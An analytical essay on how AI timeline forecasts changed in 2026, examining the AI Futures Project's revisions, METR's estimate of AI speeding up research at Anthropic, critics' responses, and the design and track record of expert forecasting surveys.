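On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into 2027. This was the group's third revision of the year. In April it had brought its dates forward by about a year and a half, and in August it had rebuilt the part of its model that estimates when the automated coder (AC) will arrive. The group explained each revision, so readers can roughly separate the effect of new evidence about AI from the effect of changes in how the group used that evidence.

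The updates emphasise different milestones. AC replaces a company's programmers and SAR replaces all its researchers, so SAR should come later. Moving from an AC in mid-2028 to an SAR in 2027 is therefore a bigger change than the difference between the two dates. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes later still. The dates below are medians except where the table gives a probability.

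| Forecast | Forecaster | AC | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | | |
| Before April | Lifland | Early 2032 | | |
| April | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | | About 1.5 years earlier than before |
| April | Lifland | Mid-2030 | | About 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August | Kokotajlo | | End of 2028 | |
| August | Lifland | | About 2030 | |
| August | Halstead | 60% by January 2030 | | |
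| November | All the authors | | In 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The reasons for the changes fall into four groups.

| Update | New data | New parameter values | New structure | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Revised time horizons, three new models | Faster doubling time, shorter required horizon | | |
| August | Staff surveys, revenue, tests of research taste | Faster gains in research taste | Uplift and revenue methods, time to train new models | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
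| November | METR's estimate for Anthropic | | Simple extrapolations to SAR, filtering of the August model | |

### Faster time horizons in April

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. They switched to METR's revised measurements and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their median estimate of the present doubling time had been 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

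A rough calculation suggests that the change in doubling time mattered most. If the horizon starts at half an hour and every doubling takes the same time, Kokotajlo's faster doubling brings a three-year horizon forward by 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gain is 11 months. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one then brings the date forward by only another 6 months in the first case and 2 months in the second. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to Lifland's required horizon.

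METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend, and the newest models continued it. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their new doubling time on this evidence and on new judgments from reanalysing data they already had. They don't say how much each contributed.

The group also cites softer evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated research sooner than the group did. The group argues that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must count slightly in its favour that some people do. The reasoning is sound, but these researchers had made similar predictions before, and the only new information about their views in April was that they hadn't backed down.

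### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons should grow superexponentially, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. Similar doubts had led Kwa, in his February note for METR, to expect uplift to give a much narrower range.

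The group added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder has to be. One extrapolates the trend in coding uplift, and the other the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each author chooses weights for the three methods, and the model uses them to combine the results. Uplift gets the most weight because it is easier to estimate how much uplift an automated coder would provide, although time horizons are easier to measure.

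A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If $u_0$ is the present uplift, $u_{AC}$ the uplift an automated coder would provide and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder (AC), and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift's excess over 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the AC's arrival in May 2028. The other rows each change one of his numbers.

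| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

No change in the table moves the date by more than about two years, whereas the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move it by 21 years. The range is narrower partly because the simple formula ignores the slowdown in compute growth that the full model assumes around 2030. Including it would push the latest dates back further. Even so, uplift does seem to give a narrower forecast, as Kwa suspected.

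The group considered all the values in the table. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since a METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to Anthropic's April staff survey averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which implies a higher figure for coding alone. The full model gives 32 for AC in the median case, but Kokotajlo used 20 because the model doesn't account for the fact that companies can use AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than human work.

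The doubling time has the weakest support. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, the group dated it to when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

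The group argues that exaggeration by staff matters little unless it has been getting worse. That is true if people overstate the excess by a constant factor, but the two surveys are hard to compare because the first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. The result also depends heavily on the first survey, because the excess was small then. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the same method gives a doubling time of almost 5 months instead of 3.5.

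### How the full model uses the new trends

For the part of the AI Futures Model that combines human and AI coding labour, the modellers have to set three things: the present uplift, the capability level at which AI can do all coding tasks, and the shape of the path to that level, which can be gradual or nearly all at once. With the time-horizon and revenue methods, they find the required capability from the trend. With the uplift method, they specify how fast uplift is growing now and calculate the required capability from that.

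While AI is far below the level of an automated coder, this produces much the same exponential growth as the simple formula. Growth speeds up closer to that level because the modellers let automation reach 100% of coding tasks. If it approached 100% without reaching it, people would always have to do some of the coding.

For the revenue method, the modellers fit a curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. ECI was rising by 15 points a year in August, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but the group expects a slowdown and uses a median of five- to sevenfold. The modellers then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder.

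This guess is hard to check because nobody has observed a company with such a system. If it is wrong by a factor of 10, the date moves by 14 months at sevenfold annual growth and 17 months at fivefold annual growth. Revenue can also rise for reasons other than capability, such as when a company uses more of its compute to serve customers or raises its profit margin. The group tries to allow for this in its choice of parameters.

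### Do the three methods support one another?

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for an automated coder. He was struck that they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

Choosing parameters without seeing the results removes one source of false agreement, but Kokotajlo already had a date in mind from April. Someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 is likely to find parameters plausible if they fit a world where that happens. The group admits that it may have subconsciously favoured its existing views, and says that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

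The same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same simulation of compute, staff and software progress. An error in that simulation would move every date in the same direction. Revenue and uplift also overlap, because companies pay for coding agents that speed up their programmers.

The agreement is also closer than one should expect from independent methods. A single plausible change to the uplift method's inputs can move its date by a year or two. If three independent estimates each had a standard error of 18 months, the earliest and latest would on average be about 2.5 years apart. Dates much closer together than this probably agree by luck or because the methods share assumptions, so they deserve little more confidence than a date from one method alone. Kokotajlo could test this by having different people choose the inputs for each method without knowing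 one another's dates.

He also compared the result with the AI 2027 scenario. If events continued at 75% of its pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He counted this as further convergence and set his date one month earlier than the model's. But the measures behind that pace include revenue and uplift, so he had already used some of this evidence.

His colleagues adjusted in the other direction. Lifland pushed back his date for an automated coder to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, and thinks his later date has proved the better one. Brendan Halstead, who published his own parameters for the first time in August, thought the model's probabilities were too high. He lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January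 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He worried, among other things, that AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit uplift.

### What August's small change in dates concealed

The group described its August dates as only slightly earlier than April's, but it had changed several other assumptions that partly offset one another.

The model now simulates the training run of the leading AI. A company can't benefit fully from a better algorithm until it has trained an AI with it, so this change makes the forecast takeoff slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

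A change to research taste works in the opposite direction. Lifland concluded from tests by P-Zero Research that AI's taste was improving faster than he had thought. He raised its rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 to 4. If his other parameters were unchanged since December, the new values would raise $m$ (how fast taste improves) from 0.248 to about 0.29, still below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration ($\beta$, or 0.315). Each doubling of taste would then take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo's rate was already 3, which, combined with Lifland's $\beta$, would put him above the threshold and make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last.

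The group also corrected an approximation that had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. This caused little error while AI contributed almost nothing. As AI's contribution grew, the model would have counted it twice, once in the current trend and again as an added speedup, and the forecast date for an automated coder would have been too early. Zvi had suspected this kind of double counting in the AI 2027 model.

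Finally, the group decided what its forecasts should assume about delays. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An author who had been allowing for delays would therefore give an earlier date even without new evidence about AI.

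Assuming that nothing slows development can affect a forecast as much as a disagreement about the technology. A forecaster might give SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 if nothing slows development, but also see a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance before 2029 is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, and the median date is later. By November a slowdown was a serious possibility. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei had called for a voluntary one, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Donald Trump opposed.

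### Filtering the model on METR's estimate

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least that size in November 2026.

The simple uplift model helps explain why. With Kokotajlo's August values, coding uplift would have reached only about 2.5 by mid-November. Under the rough conversion in which an uplift of 14 produces a multiplier of 1.7, an uplift of 2.5 produces a multiplier of about 1.2. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had similarly expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

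The group then kept the August equations and parameter distributions but selected only the simulated paths whose multiplier matched METR's estimate for November. Among those paths, the median date for SAR was February 2027. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it was closer to SAR than in most of the original simulations.

When the group also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, but the paths selected on November alone had typically risen even faster. If the multiplier's excess over 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, growth in that excess from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November brings the multiplier to 10 after another year, while growth from 0.1 to 0.7 brings it to 10 after only eight months. The forecast therefore depends on how recently AI began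 to help substantially, as well as on how much it helps now.

Filtering on a multiplier of 1.7 also treats METR's very uncertain estimate as a fact. If the August distribution was at all reliable, the true multiplier was probably lower than 1.7, because that distribution had given lower values a much higher probability.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 70% chance that the multiplier is 1.2, a 26% chance that it is 1.4 and a 4% chance that it is 1.7. An investigation then produces an estimate of 1.7. It would always produce that estimate if the multiplier were 1.7, but would also do so 60% of the time if it were 1.4 and 30% of the time if it were 1.2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the multiplier is 1.7 rises from 4% to only about 10%, while the chance that it is 1.2 remains above 50%.

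This argument is only as sound as the August distribution. A result that the modellers thought had less than a 4% chance is also evidence that their model is wrong. If it is wrong, its low probabilities aren't a good reason to keep the estimate low. But a faulty model is a poor basis for predicting what happens after November, and its most extreme paths depend on the tails of its parameter distributions, where the modellers had the least evidence.

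Filtering is also limited to explanations that the model contains. The model can reach a multiplier of 1.7 if AI's research taste is unusually good, so the selected paths are ones where AI has good taste and improves quickly afterwards. If the real cause was something the model treats as fixed, such as extra compute for experiments at Anthropic, filtering would still attribute the multiplier to AI and lead to a forecast of rapid takeoff.

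### The agreement among the November methods

Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods to date SAR.

| Method | How it works | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Selects simulated paths with a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Extends the recent improvement in AI's taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growing effect of each extra ECI point on research uplift | July or December 2027 |
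| Anthropic's automation levels | Extends the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that the software loop sustains itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The two research taste dates differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about its parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the later date comes from assuming that the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate. The earlier date comes from assuming that there was no meaningful automation a year before, so the whole speed-up has happened since. As in the filtered model, a more recent start implies steeper growth and an earlier date.

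Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and starts from the recent acceleration that METR measured. The filtered model uses METR's estimate directly. The uplift per ECI point and labour uplift methods can both use the same reports from Anthropic staff, which may be inflated. The automation levels also come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was partly temporary, or its staff have a distorted view of it, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

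Davidson's toy model adds the least evidence. It gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, and the group infers that SAR would come sometime in 2027. But estimates of $r$ can't establish whether software improvements are enough, so the 2027 date depends on assuming that they are, which is the main point in dispute.

The agreement is more useful as evidence about the feedback loop. The research taste, labour uplift and automation-level methods all leave out further acceleration from automated research, yet two of the three still give 2027. If the loop strengthens, all three dates are too late. The filtered model includes further acceleration and gives a date five to seven months earlier than the research taste method, although part of that difference comes from its higher starting level of taste. So the group's 2027 dates depend mainly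 on METR's estimate of the present speed-up being right and the recent pace continuing, rather than on AI speeding up research much more than it already does.

That estimate had a large effect on the group's forecasts. In a statement that Zvi quotes, Lifland said his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028. The group says many factors influenced its forecasts, but that METR's report was the most important.

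### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model's parameters and equations but reached no strong conclusion, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. The first of their leading explanations concerns AI's coding as it approaches the automated coder's level. In the August model, coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. If the model understated how much nearly complete automation of coding adds to that number, it would have predicted too small a multiplier in late 2026.

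The filtered paths suggest research taste as another candidate. In August, Halstead had already mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on P-Zero Research's tests. But those tests use tasks with checkable answers, and much of the skill in choosing research directions involves questions that take months to answer.

If the model underestimated coding, the gain may level off once AI does nearly all the coding and experiment compute becomes the constraint. If it underestimated taste, progress could continue to accelerate, because better taste gets more out of each experiment. The model could also be roughly right and METR's estimate too high. A forecaster has to choose among these explanations before extrapolating from 1.7, and the November update doesn't settle which is right.

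The comparison with AI 2027 is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues say that reality is five months ahead of the scenario if the multiplier is 1.7, but roughly on schedule if it is the software-only figure of 2.4.

### Responses to the November forecast

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra compute for experiments probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. METR had not ruled out this cause. He thinks Anthropic very likely gave its researchers more compute for experiments, because a company has good reason to do so if AI makes them more productive. He calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's uplift.

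He also doubts the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Even a sevenfold uplift would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

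Asking people about trade-offs is better than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would lose. But their answers are still guesses, and they work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. Multiplying his numbers, 1.24 and 1.11, gives an acceleration of less than 1.4, which is within METR's plausible range but far below its central estimate of 1.9. Either the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated or something else contributed.

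Google DeepMind's models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic but were competitive again by November, which gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. If better internal AI gave the leaders a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker models should have found it hard to catch up. He accepts that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models, so this is only weak evidence. Naam, who found much slower growth in AI's success on everyday work at OpenAI, disputes the forecast on other grounds.

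Tadepalli's objection to the TED-AI forecast applies even if METR's number is right. An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. METR studied only how much AI helps with AI research, so its findings are not good evidence that the step from SAR to TED-AI will be quick. The group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on this step, and if SAR arrives late in 2027, even a short delay could push TED-AI into 2028. In August, Halstead had allowed for unknown delays by giving a quarter of his simulations at least six months between AC and TED-AI.

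Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it is only possible. In *AI #194*, he advises people to prepare both for a drastic 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life looking mostly normal.

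He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that their research was speeding up. This criticism is partly fair for the AI Futures Project, which knew in August that Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift and gave the reports limited weight. But Anthropic didn't publish its first estimate of an acceleration of at least 1.5 until September. All three of the group's updates in 2026 moved its dates earlier, but that isn't strong evidence that it reacted slowly. If a forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way one time in four. The group's revisions in 2025 had moved its dates later.

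According to Zvi, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that he expected very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. A takeover requires more than an AI that is good at research, so his warning doesn't give a date for SAR. He was also responding to METR's report, so his view doesn't independently confirm the group's forecast.

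Measuring the multiplier again in May 2027 would do more to settle the disagreement between Zvi and the group than waiting to see whether SAR arrives by the end of that year. If the group gave SAR a 60% chance of arriving by then and Zvi gave it 40%, its absence would favour Zvi by only three to two. If the multiplier's excess over 1 really grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in the six months to November 2026 and keeps growing by the same factor, the multiplier will be about 3.5 by May. If a one-time increase in experiment compute caused much of the acceleration, the multiplier should still be below 2.

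## What expert surveys and interviews add

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Zvi publish the reasoning behind their dates, so readers can see how much each date depends on AI speeding up AI research. Most surveys collect only the dates. A respondent who answers "2040" may be counting on automated research or may not have considered it, and the survey's median combines both kinds of answer. Interviewers can separate them with conditional elicitation, in which they first ask how likely a speed-up is, then ask for the date twice, once assuming the speed-up happens and once assuming it doesn't.

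### Same date, different reasons

In an invented example, two experts both give a milestone an even chance of arriving by the end of 2040.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large speed-up from automated research | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2040 with the speed-up | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2040 without it | 40% | 10% |
| Overall chance by 2040 | 50% | 50% |
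| Median date with the speed-up | 2031 | 2037 |
| Median date without it | 2045 | 2119 |

The overall chance is a weighted average. For Expert A, it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%. The two median dates assume that, starting in 2027, the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already.

Two respondents, A and B, could give the same median date but differ in how much it depends on whether automated AI research speeds up progress. If a speed-up were proven, A's median would move about ten years earlier and B's only about three. If it were proven that there will be no speed-up, A's median would move five years later and B's would move into the next century. A survey that asked only for the date would miss this difference.

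The gap between an expert's two dates reflects more than the speed-up. If AI can automate research, it may also be easier to improve for other reasons, and the expert's conditional answer reflects those reasons too.

Redwood Research's post on easily checked software tasks puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, and describes these guesses as unstable. This answers only the first question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists answered a similar pair of questions. They gave an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14% chance and predicted that it could greatly increase GDP growth, even though their overall forecasts stayed close to historical trends.

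Forecasters can also supply a model's inputs instead of a date. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* discusses an Epoch AI model whose default inputs give a median of 2036 for transformative AI. Because the defaults extrapolate historical trends, readers can tell that they add no new speed-up from automated research, whereas a survey median of 2036 would not show whether respondents had assumed one.

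### A pilot on faster progress

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters conditional questions about automated AI research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports the answers of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The superforecasters had either placed in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency or been highly accurate on a public forecasting site.

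For the main question, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. The test is demanding because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year during the two-year period. If added computation supplied half of the earlier growth and kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be five times as fast as before.

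| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Only the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as an increase in forecasters' estimates to 18%, which reads as if both groups' estimates rose to that level.

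METR concludes that learning whether AI can do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, since the gap between the groups shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But the smaller gap applies only if AI succeeds. The experts' answers also suggest that the result would barely change their forecast. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of success and accepts both the experts' overall forecast and their forecast given success must put the chance of acceleration at 19.5% if AI fails, almost the same as if it succeeds. Under these figures, the result could make a large difference only if the experts were already nearly certain that AI would succeed. A group's medians needn't fit together as one person's probabilities do, so this is a reason to look at individual answers rather than proof of a mistake.

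With so few participants, one or two people can change a median considerably. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR says the sample doesn't represent AI experts in general.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

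Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), while superforecasters were split. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of faster research and still give very different dates for AGI, because they disagree about how much capability the extra effective compute would add.

### The panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

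Both dates are for the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that a company kept for its own research wouldn't count, however capable it was. More than half of the panel must also agree that AGI exists, so the dates are partly forecasts of the panel's opinion.

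The dates also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional median was 2050 and their 75% point was 2065, so rough interpolation puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The 2050 date is not directly comparable with Lifland's dates, which allow for the chance of "never".

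The AGI question doesn't cover whether AI will speed up research. The institute designed an earlier round, in November and December 2025, to address this, but the published highlights concern programming scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres. These are indirect signs of automated research, and they don't show what AGI date the panel would give with or without a speed-up.

### How the short-range forecasts have fared

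In the spring round, panellists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. By that date, almost all the progress the panel had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

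The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every 7 months, which is METR's long-run pace, but going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling no faster than about every two years. A forecaster could have a reason to expect such a slowdown, such as a shortage of compute. But many panellists may have picked 2030 as a cautious round number without working out what it implied.

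In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey round on AI research, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute acknowledges that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and says it found the same for three other benchmarks in earlier research.

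A reader's comment under the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than all of them combined. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result, since a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. But the result is much weaker evidence of a four-year error than it appears from the percentages alone.

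Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes and found the median almost exactly right on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved). The main error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, but the large errors in these examples are all underestimates.

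These records cover about a year, while the AGI dates are decades away, and forecasts of that kind take a long time to test. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the panellists who predict benchmarks best and then look at their views on other questions. That would be useful only if skill at forecasting test scores carries over to judging how much the tests differ from real research.

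### Wording and dates

AI Impacts, which has repeatedly surveyed machine learning researchers, has asked them directly about an "intelligence explosion." In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents estimated what would happen within two years of machines becoming able to outperform people at every task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks and a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement worldwide. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25% for the first and from 5% to 50% for the second.

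These questions concern only what happens after the milestone. A respondent could think an intelligence explosion very likely and still have given a date that assumes no help from AI beforehand. The answers are therefore evidence about the length of takeoff, but they don't show how much AI help with research respondents assumed when they gave their dates.

The dates in these surveys have moved abruptly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. The 2022 AI Impacts survey gave the same date for a stricter milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, 2,778 researchers gave that stricter milestone an even chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

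Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Researchers can ask, for example, for the year by which the milestone has an even chance of being reached, or for the chance that it is reached by a given year. A new framing could therefore produce a change as large as the apparent 13-year one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but those surveys used similar questions, so framing probably doesn't explain it. Framing still makes comparisons between different surveys, or between a survey and a model, very unreliable.

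Definitions also affect forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. In July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts moved from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions that require robotics. The 2032 date is 15 years before the researchers' 2047, but the tasks and forecasters differ, and the survey took place almost three years earlier.

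A wording problem also affected one of LEAP's best-known results. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. Panellists had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of colleagues to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The panellist would then predict a 30% share, one and a half times their own probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording, including in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. This format will let the institute score the answers in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast progress was.

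*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, raises the separate objection that even the slowest of the survey's three scenarios includes a lot of progress, which might lead respondents to treat stagnation as implausible. Adding a scenario with almost no progress would test this.

### What researchers say in interviews

Interviews can reveal reasons that surveys miss. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and the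 risks.

Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about the last step. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it through continued improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected large obstacles that would require new ideas.

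One professor thought AI could automate researchers' work by searching through the many choices involved in building a model, given enough computing power. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce the ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

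These disputes appear as parameters in the models. Someone who sees a clear path expects research taste to improve along with coding, while someone who expects obstacles might accept an early date for the automated coder but a much later one for the superhuman AI researcher. Compute, which came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, corresponds to the elasticity of substitution in the economic models. This overlap isn't independent support for the models, because the interviewer asked whether participants had read AI 2027 and described the scenario to those who hadn't.

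The definition of an intelligence explosion was also loose. Participants heard that AI would develop better AI, "resulting in exponential growth", and that the process would eventually need no people. In the simple economic model, exponential growth is the threshold case, $r = 1$, where the growth rate stays constant. Participants who agreed that an explosion was possible may have had different speeds in mind. One of them expected the change to be gradual, with no clear starting point.

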